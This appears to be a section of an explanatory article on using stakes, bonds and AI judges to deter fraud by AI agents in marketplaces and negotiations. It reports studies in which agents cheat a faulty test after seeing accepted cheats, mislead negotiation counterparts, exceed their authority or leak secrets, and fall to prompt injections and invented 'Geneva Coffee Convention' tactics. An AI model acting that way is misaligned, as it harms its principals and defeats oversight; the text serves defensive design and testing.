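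Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting reviews only from clients who can show a payment or a completed task. A claimant can get around this by sending $10 from one of his accounts to another, so that the review costs him only the transaction fee. A 5% marketplace commission would raise the cost to 50 cents, but honest clients would pay it too. Xiong and colleagues would also limit the combined influence of accounts funded from the same source, and require reviewers to stake more when their scores carry more weight.

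### Stealing once and starting again

An honestly earned reputation may not keep an agent honest. In the model that Gatta and colleagues analyze, clients give an agent more business when its average score is higher and its record is longer. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of what clients entrusted to it and starts again with a damaged reputation or a new name.

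With the baseline figures given earlier, an agent entrusted with 100 in each period can earn 6 or steal 70, and a fresh start costs 5. If it values income in the next period at 95% of income now, and its business stays the same, honest work is worth

6 + 6 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.95² + … = 6/0.05 = 120

apart from the cost of effort. Theft brings 65 plus whatever the new identity can earn. If clients avoid newcomers, the agent stays honest.

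A less patient agent, which values income in the next period at 90% of the same income now, may steal only after it becomes successful. When clients entrust it with 10, honest work is worth 6 and theft brings 7 − 5 = 2. When they entrust it with 100, honest work is worth 60 and theft brings 70 − 5 = 65. A good reputation can therefore increase the risk of theft, because it attracts more money to steal.

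The stake needed to deter theft depends on how quickly an agent can rebuild its business under a new identity. The next table uses the patient agent and assumes that locking up the stake costs nothing and that the agent earns nothing under the new identity until its business has fully recovered.

| Periods until full income resumes | Smallest stake that deters theft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 5 | 38 |
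| 10 | 17 |
| 16 or more | 0 |

Marketplaces can slow a thief's recovery by giving newcomers little business, but this also hurts honest newcomers. They can also wipe out the thief's record. In most of Gatta and colleagues' simulations, agents had less reason to steal when misconduct forced them to start from nothing than when they kept their long record with a lower score.

Even when stakes deter fraud, raising the required stake never makes an honest agent in the model put more effort into its work, and may lead it to put in less, because tying up capital makes additional business less profitable. Requiring too large a stake, such as 60 when capital costs 10% per period, could even increase fraud, since an agent that earns nothing from honest work has no future income to protect. Gatta and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it for future work.

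A marketplace can avoid such large stakes by verifying the identity of each agent's principal, the person or company behind it. A banned principal then has to find someone else to register in its place. If that costs 50 instead of 5, the stake in the first row of the table falls from 59 to 14. But verification costs money, reduces privacy and excludes honest people without the right documents, and someone has to run it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents on the open internet have no central governing authority, and they list identity standards for agents among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

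### AI judges that make the same mistakes

An AI judge can favor a claimant without taking a bribe if the claimant's agent runs on the same model. The claimant can test false reports on his own copy of the model until it accepts one, then submit that report. A judge that catches 80% of ordinary lies may catch almost none that have passed this test, so the claimant would seldom lose his stake. An honest agent may also make the same error as the judge, and neither will detect it.

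Adding judges helps less when their errors overlap. Sun and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel of n is worth when any two judges' errors have correlation ρ:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.8 independent judges. If each judge errs 20% of the time, a majority of nine independent judges would be wrong in about 2% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the majority could still be wrong in 10% or more of cases, no matter how many judges joined.

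Using different models doesn't guarantee independent judgments. Sun and colleagues asked AI models to judge 120 answers that people had already rated, 72 of which fell below the chosen standard. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B wrongly approved 19 of the 72. Google's Gemma 4 E4B gave a usable verdict on 17 of those 19 and approved them all, so the second opinion caught none of the mistakes. The two models may share a blind spot, or Gemma may be lenient.

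The target can choose the judge's model at random from several developers' models and keep it secret until the claimant has submitted his evidence. He can also have a person check a random sample, or use a test that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as counting coins. These precautions cost more than a single automated verdict.

One judge's mistake can also encourage other claimants to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. The agents had not agreed with one another to cheat. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

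A strict judge didn't fully solve the problem. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In networks of 256 agents where no accepted cheats were shown, cheating after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without. But after the record had shown a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

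Rejection cost these agents no money, so the experiments don't show whether a visible forfeiture would have deterred them. They suggest, though, that a target shouldn't treat the judge's errors as independent. If the judge misses one lie in five at random, a hundred liars who each post 12.5 to take 10 expect to break even. If they all copy a trick that the judge has already accepted, they take 1,000 and lose nothing. The holder can guard against this by keeping every stake for some time after the ruling, so that whoever discovers the trick can reopen the earlier cases, but honest claimants then wait longer for their money.

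## How an AI agent can demand stakes in a negotiation

AI agents already bargain for people. For a week in December 2025, about seventy people at Anthropic let agents built on Claude buy and sell for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, according to *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026). Reid and colleagues report that since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to authorize an agent to complete purchases through Mastercard. People can now make extravagant offers to AI agents, and experiments suggest that an agent shouldn't rely on either the other side's honesty or its own skepticism.

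### How agents treat claims they can't check

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a University of Edinburgh study, had pairs of agents haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller had a minimum. In some games, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only its own and the range in which its counterpart's limit lay. They exchanged messages and offers for up to six rounds. GPT-5.2, also one of the five models tested, then scored each conversation on two scales.

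| Score | Honesty of the informed agent | Credulity of the uninformed agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright | Ignores the other agent's claims |
| 1 | Misleads without strictly lying | Engages, but skeptically |
| 2 | Withholds information without lying | Weighs claims critically |
| 3 | Is open while pursuing its own interest | Tends to trust |
| 4 | Helps even against its own interest | Trusts fully, even against its own interest |

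The five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty when they were informed, and between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity when they weren't. Informed agents therefore usually misled the other side, which was a little too trusting. When neither agent knew the other's limit, credulity scores were lower, between 1.44 and 2.05.

The informed agents gained nothing from misleading the others. The uninformed agent got 58% to 70% of the available gain, contrary to game theory's prediction, because it opened with an ambitious price and the informed agent moved toward it. But the uninformed agent always knew what the goods were worth to it, which limited the harm a false claim could do. The target of an extravagant offer lacks that protection because it doesn't know whether the reward exists.

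Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that depended only on its share of the gain. Trained sellers raised the price by 35% or 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method, and their honesty score fell by up to 0.72. Trained buyers lowered the price by 45%, and their honesty score fell by 0.35. They also became slightly more credulous in games where neither side knew the other's limit. In one of the seller experiments, buyers lost money because the average price rose above their limit. A model trained in both roles could make excessive demands in messages as bland as before, so a filter for suspicious language would miss them. A rule that rejects any price above the buyer's limit would stop such demands from sellers.

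Erdogan and colleagues give an example of a false claim about cost. A seller built on Claude Sonnet 5 could supply an item for 22.4, and a buyer built on GPT-5.1 valued it at 26.6. The buyer offered 25. The seller noted privately that this would earn it 2.6, but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer then reasoned that the cost was "likely somewhat above 25" and made a last offer of 26, which the seller refused, so both lost a profitable trade. Erdogan and colleagues caution that one conversation doesn't prove that the claim changed the result or that the seller meant to deceive. A stake on the claim wouldn't have been practical, since someone would have had to audit the seller's costs to settle a dispute over a total gain of 4.2.

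Agents do better when they can check a claim themselves. In another of these conversations, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised GPT-5.1's share of the gain from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent, which knew both sides' values, objected and got a more even deal.

### Services with and without liability

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates markets for services that the buyer can't judge, such as car repairs, with GPT-5.1 playing all the roles. Each consumer has a big problem or a small one with equal probability, and only the expert knows which. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer, who can instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

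In one-round markets with no rules, experts always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, whether they had no stated goal or were told to maximize their own payoff. No consumer hired either group. When a liability rule forced experts to solve every problem, all the consumers took part. These experts charged about 8, so consumers kept 2 of the 10, slightly more than they would have got by staying out.

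The liability rule made cheating on the treatment impossible, whereas a stake only penalizes it. The experiment therefore supports guarantees that always work, but provides little evidence about a bond that depends on a judge who makes mistakes.

Erlei and Meub also found that consumers looked at prices and ignored incentives. In another version of the market, experts had to charge for the treatment they gave. Experts with no stated goal charged an average of 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, earning 2 and 1. They had a reason to give everyone the cheap treatment, yet every consumer hired one of them. Experts told to maximize their own payoff charged 5 and 9. They earned 3 from either treatment, so they had no reason to cheat, but no consumer hired them. A buyer that chooses by price alone is easy to exploit with extravagant offers.

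Repeating the market for 16 rounds lowered prices, which led nearly all the consumers to take part, but the experts still planned to cheat. Letting consumers recognize individual experts had mixed effects. When the experts were self-interested, the four consumers together earned $55 if they could recognize them and $160 if they couldn't, compared with the $102 they would have earned by staying out. When the experts had no stated goal, the consumers earned $184 with recognition and $103 without it. An agent therefore shouldn't treat its own experience with a seller as a reliable substitute for a stake.

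### Fake awards and absurd excuses

In Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), 100 simulated customers bought from 300 simulated businesses. Some businesses advertised fake awards and reviews. Others put instructions for the customer's agent in their messages, an attack called prompt injection. Customers' agents running on GPT-4o or either of two small open models sent every payment to the dishonest business when it used prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the attacks. Most models accepted the first proposal they received instead of waiting to compare it with others.

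A follow-up by Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, found that models handled familiar pressure tactics well but sometimes gave in to absurd ones. A seller's agent had ten coffee beans that it valued at $4 each. The buyers' agents drew on about 30,000 bargaining strategies that a language model had generated from Wikipedia articles. One buyer's agent cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that limited the price to $2 a bean. Another said its payment algorithm couldn't go any higher. The seller's agent accepted a loss in 0.2% of negotiations when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5% on GPT-5 and 17.1% on the small Qwen3-4B. Without these strategies, GPT-5 never accepted a loss in 1,000 negotiations.

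Even a 0.5% success rate is dangerous when attempts are free. Someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse the message that worked.

Telling an agent to be careful helps only a little. In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), buyers built on four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, closed nearly every deal but left almost all the gain to the seller. Instructions to check every source and push for the best outcome helped GPT-5.4 most, but raised its share of the gain by only 12 percentage points. An agent therefore needs some limits that don't depend on how well it judges a conversation.

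### A procedure for demanding a stake

When someone asks an agent to pay before a promise comes true, the agent can follow these steps:

1. Restate the offer as a claim with a date and a test that somebody can carry out.
2. Limit what its principal could lose.
3. Choose escrow, a bond, a guarantor or a bet.
4. Estimate how often the judge would catch a false claim (q) and wrongly punish a true one (e).
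5. Calculate the smallest stake that protects the principal and the largest that an honest claimant would accept.
6. Check who controls the holder and the judge, and what the staked asset is worth.
7. Refuse, or ask a human, if no stake works.

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. The strongest experimental evidence is for limits that a program enforces outside the model. TruthMarketTwin's results suggest that sellers built on language models cheat less when they can post stakes, but the judge in its experiments never made mistakes. The formulas for the size of the stake are theoretical and assume that whoever controls the claimant's agent wants to avoid losing money.

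### A $10,000 payment for cheap computing

Suppose a company's purchasing agent is looking for computing capacity. The company usually pays $2 per GPU-hour (an hour's use of one graphics processor). An unfamiliar seller offers 100,000 GPU-hours, worth $200,000 at that price, for $10,000 in advance. When the agent hesitates, the seller offers 200,000 hours for the same $10,000.

The second offer should make the agent more suspicious. If electricity costs the seller 6 cents per GPU-hour, delivering on the first offer would cost at least $6,000 and delivering on the second at least $12,000. An honest seller would lose money on the second offer, so the agent asks why anyone would make it and returns to the first.

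The agent restates the first offer as a claim that the company will have access to 100 GPUs of a named type by noon on January 11, and that they will then run its jobs for 1,000 hours. A test program will run sample jobs on all 100 machines at once, at random times, so that the seller can't present the same 20 machines five times. The seller passes if the machines do at least 95% of the promised work. If the test program breaks down, the holder keeps the stake until someone repeats the test.

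The company lets the agent spend up to $2,000 on its own, so this purchase needs a human's approval in any case. If the seller fails to deliver, the company will have to spend an extra $500 to rent machines at short notice. A stake couldn't undo a leak of confidential data, so the agent won't put confidential data on the seller's machines.

The form of the stake depends on the seller's situation.

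| Situation | Suitable form |
|---|---|
| The seller already has the machines | Escrow with a small bond |
| The seller needs money first and has other assets | A bond, with payment in stages |
| The seller needs money first and has no spare assets | A guarantor that can inspect the seller's business |
| The seller only makes a prediction, such as that prices will halve by March | A bet |

If the agent uses ERC-8183 for the escrow, it has to add the bond through a hook.

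Next, the agent needs figures for q and e. Suppose the company has tried its test on 20 staged frauds and caught 18, and on 50 genuine rentals and wrongly failed one. These results suggest a q of 90% and an e of 2%, but the samples are small. If the test really caught fewer than 72% of frauds, it would have less than a 5% chance of catching 18 or more out of 20. By the same reasoning, e could be as high as about 9%. The agent therefore cautiously uses 0.7 for q and 0.09 for e. These figures may still be too optimistic, since a real fraudster can look for a trick that the staged frauds didn't include. Verifiable Agent Insurance showed in its customer service tests that even familiar tasks can be hard to check.

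With a capital cost of 0.01 for a two-month wait, the earlier formulas give these bonds:

| Payment | Bond that deters a fraudster | Bond that also covers the company's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 in advance | $14,100 | $15,000 |
| Four advance payments of $2,500, with a check before each new one | $6,700 | $7,500 |
| $10,000 in escrow until the work is done | $4,200 | $5,000 |

The middle row assumes that a fraudster who passes the first check will pass all the others with the same trick. He would then collect an average of 0.7 × $2,500 + 0.3 × $10,000 = $4,750. If each check had an independent chance of catching him, a smaller bond would be enough.

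An honest seller who spends $6,000 on delivery would accept a bond of up to $40,000 when the company pays in advance, and up to $31,000 with escrow. The agent can therefore ask for a sizable bond without driving away an honest seller. It starts by asking for escrow and a $5,000 bond. If the seller can't pay for six weeks of electricity without some of the money up front, the agent offers four advance payments and asks for a $7,500 bond.

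The seller might insist on using its own usage dashboard to judge whether it delivered. A fraudster can fill a dashboard with invented numbers, so the agent puts q at 0.1. Protecting the company would then take a bond of $105,000 for payment in advance or $95,000 with escrow, far more than an honest seller would accept. The agent therefore refuses or asks a human to propose a better test.

Before paying, the agent contacts the holder at an address that didn't come from the seller. It asks whether the seller could withdraw the deposit without anyone else's approval, and whether the same deposit backs promises to other buyers. It also checks whether the deposited asset would be worth enough if the seller forfeited it. Computing credits issued by the seller would be a poor stake, because they are valuable only if the seller has working computers. If the offer is a fraud, the seller loses nothing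 by forfeiting them and the company gains nothing. A cryptocurrency might lose 40% of its value during the two months, so the agent would need about $8,300 worth at the start to have $5,000 left after such a fall.

A free trial can provide further evidence that the seller has the machines. Three days on 100 GPUs would cost an honest seller about $430 in electricity, while a fraudster without machines would have to rent them for $14,400, which is more than he could steal. The trial is therefore an informative costly signal, but a criminal who has hacked someone else's machines could also pass it, and a seller with real machines could still switch them off after being paid.

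### What an agent can stake

Since the law doesn't generally let an AI agent own property, an agent usually stakes its principal's money. The risk of losing that money gives the principal a reason to supervise the agent and stop it from making promises the principal can't keep. The risk affects the agent's own behavior only if the agent's instructions or training make it avoid such losses.

A claimant could also stake prepaid credits from a large, independent computing company. The credits keep their value even if the claim is false, but the target should check that the company lets customers transfer them. If it doesn't, forfeiting the credits would still hurt the claimant but wouldn't compensate the target.

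An agent could also ask for a certificate. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes a market in which auditors test whether an agent obeys constraints, resists invented facts and changes its position when it should. The lowest of the three results determines the agent's tier, which limits the total penalties it can owe on its open contracts. A certificate weakens as it ages, a failed spot check moves the agent to a lower tier, and any change to the underlying model invalidates the certificate. The market would accept only tasks whose success a program can verify, such as renting GPUs, so it would exclude an offer of happy days.

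Losing a high tier would cost an agent future business, so a certificate resembles a stake. In Baxi's design, however, an agent loses its tier by failing an audit, so an agent that passes every audit could defraud a buyer and stay certified. The certificate would work as a conditional stake only if proven fraud canceled it and the principal couldn't cheaply obtain another under a disposable identity.

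Baxi proves that an agent's penalties can't exceed the limit for its tier, which follows almost directly from the rule that imposes the limit. The proof doesn't establish a limit on the harm to a buyer, which can be much larger than the penalty. The market is a theoretical design, and Baxi doesn't test how agents would behave in it.

### Liability and authority

Someone with assets has to be liable when an agent breaks its promise. Baxi holds an agent responsible for the violations of any subagent it delegates a task to, and requires the subagent to have a sufficient certificate of its own. If neither agent owns anything, a principal with assets has to be liable. The purchasing agent should therefore find out which company will owe the money and whether that company has any assets.

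An agent making an offer may promise a bond that its principal never authorized. A deposit that the holder already has is safer than a promise, because the target won't need to sue a principal who denies agreeing to it. If the target relies on a promise, it should ask for the principal's signed permission, confirm that permission through a separate channel, and check that it covers the amount of the bond.

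The purchasing agent's authority needs equally clear limits. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open models as representatives of a simulated person in refund disputes, private sales and similar negotiations. The agents could accept good terms on their own, had to ask before accepting mediocre ones, and could never accept terms below a set limit. They made a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes, depending on the model. Across models, 48% of agreements violated the agent's duties of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. When the person tightened the limit partway through, 13% of later agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

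A spending limit should cover all of an agent's open commitments, including fees and deposits for disputes. Otherwise, a fraudster who knows that the agent can spend $2,000 without approval could ask for $1,900 under each of five names. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on an agent's total spending and rate of activity, along with a written policy that sets out which counterparties it may deal with, how much it may risk with them and when it must withdraw.

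### Attacks that make an agent skip the demand

A fraudster who can't afford a stake can try to persuade the agent not to ask for one. When the other side's message contained an injected instruction, agents in Liu's tests followed it in 5% to 57% of episodes. One such instruction, disguised as an automated compliance check, was to provide a customer's passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B provided both. A seller could use the same disguise to claim that the stake has arrived or that company policy waives it.

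Invented laws and policies had no measurable effect on average in Liu's tests. Huang and colleagues describe a fake coffee treaty that did work, perhaps because they also tried thousands of other strategies. A determined fraudster can try as many, so an average over a few standard tricks may understate the danger.

The best defense is to make the decision to pay outside the conversation. A separate program can hold the company's money and release it only after an approved holder confirms that it is holding a large enough stake. Liu tested a simpler guard of this kind on Qwen3.5-9B. It blocked nearly all unauthorized agreements but didn't significantly raise the share of negotiations that the agent handled correctly, partly because it did nothing to stop the agent from revealing secrets.

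Erdogan and colleagues found another reason for such a guard. In 270 negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept a price that would have lost it money, and a safeguard blocked every attempt. In 11 of these cases, the model wrote in its notes that it should reject the price, so better reasoning alone wouldn't have prevented those mistakes.

The company should also approve the judges in advance and store an estimate of q for each one where the model can't edit it. If the model could change q during a conversation, the seller might persuade it that the dashboard is 99% reliable. The bond for paying $10,000 in advance would then fall from $105,000 to $10,600, which a fraudster would gladly post if the dashboard really exposed his fraud only one time in ten.

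The agent shouldn't know the times of the random tests either, because it might reveal them to the seller, who could then rent machines for just those hours. The models in Liu's study revealed their principal's limit to the other side in 2% to 80% of episodes.

When the agent asks a human, the fraudster's story may deceive that person instead. The request should therefore leave out the sales pitch and state the dated claim, the stake the agent asked for and the seller's answer. Before giving the agent access to money, the company can have testers play dishonest sellers, as Reid and colleagues recommend. The tests can include machine-generated absurdities like those Huang and colleagues used. The testers succeed if they get the agent to send a payment without the required stake.
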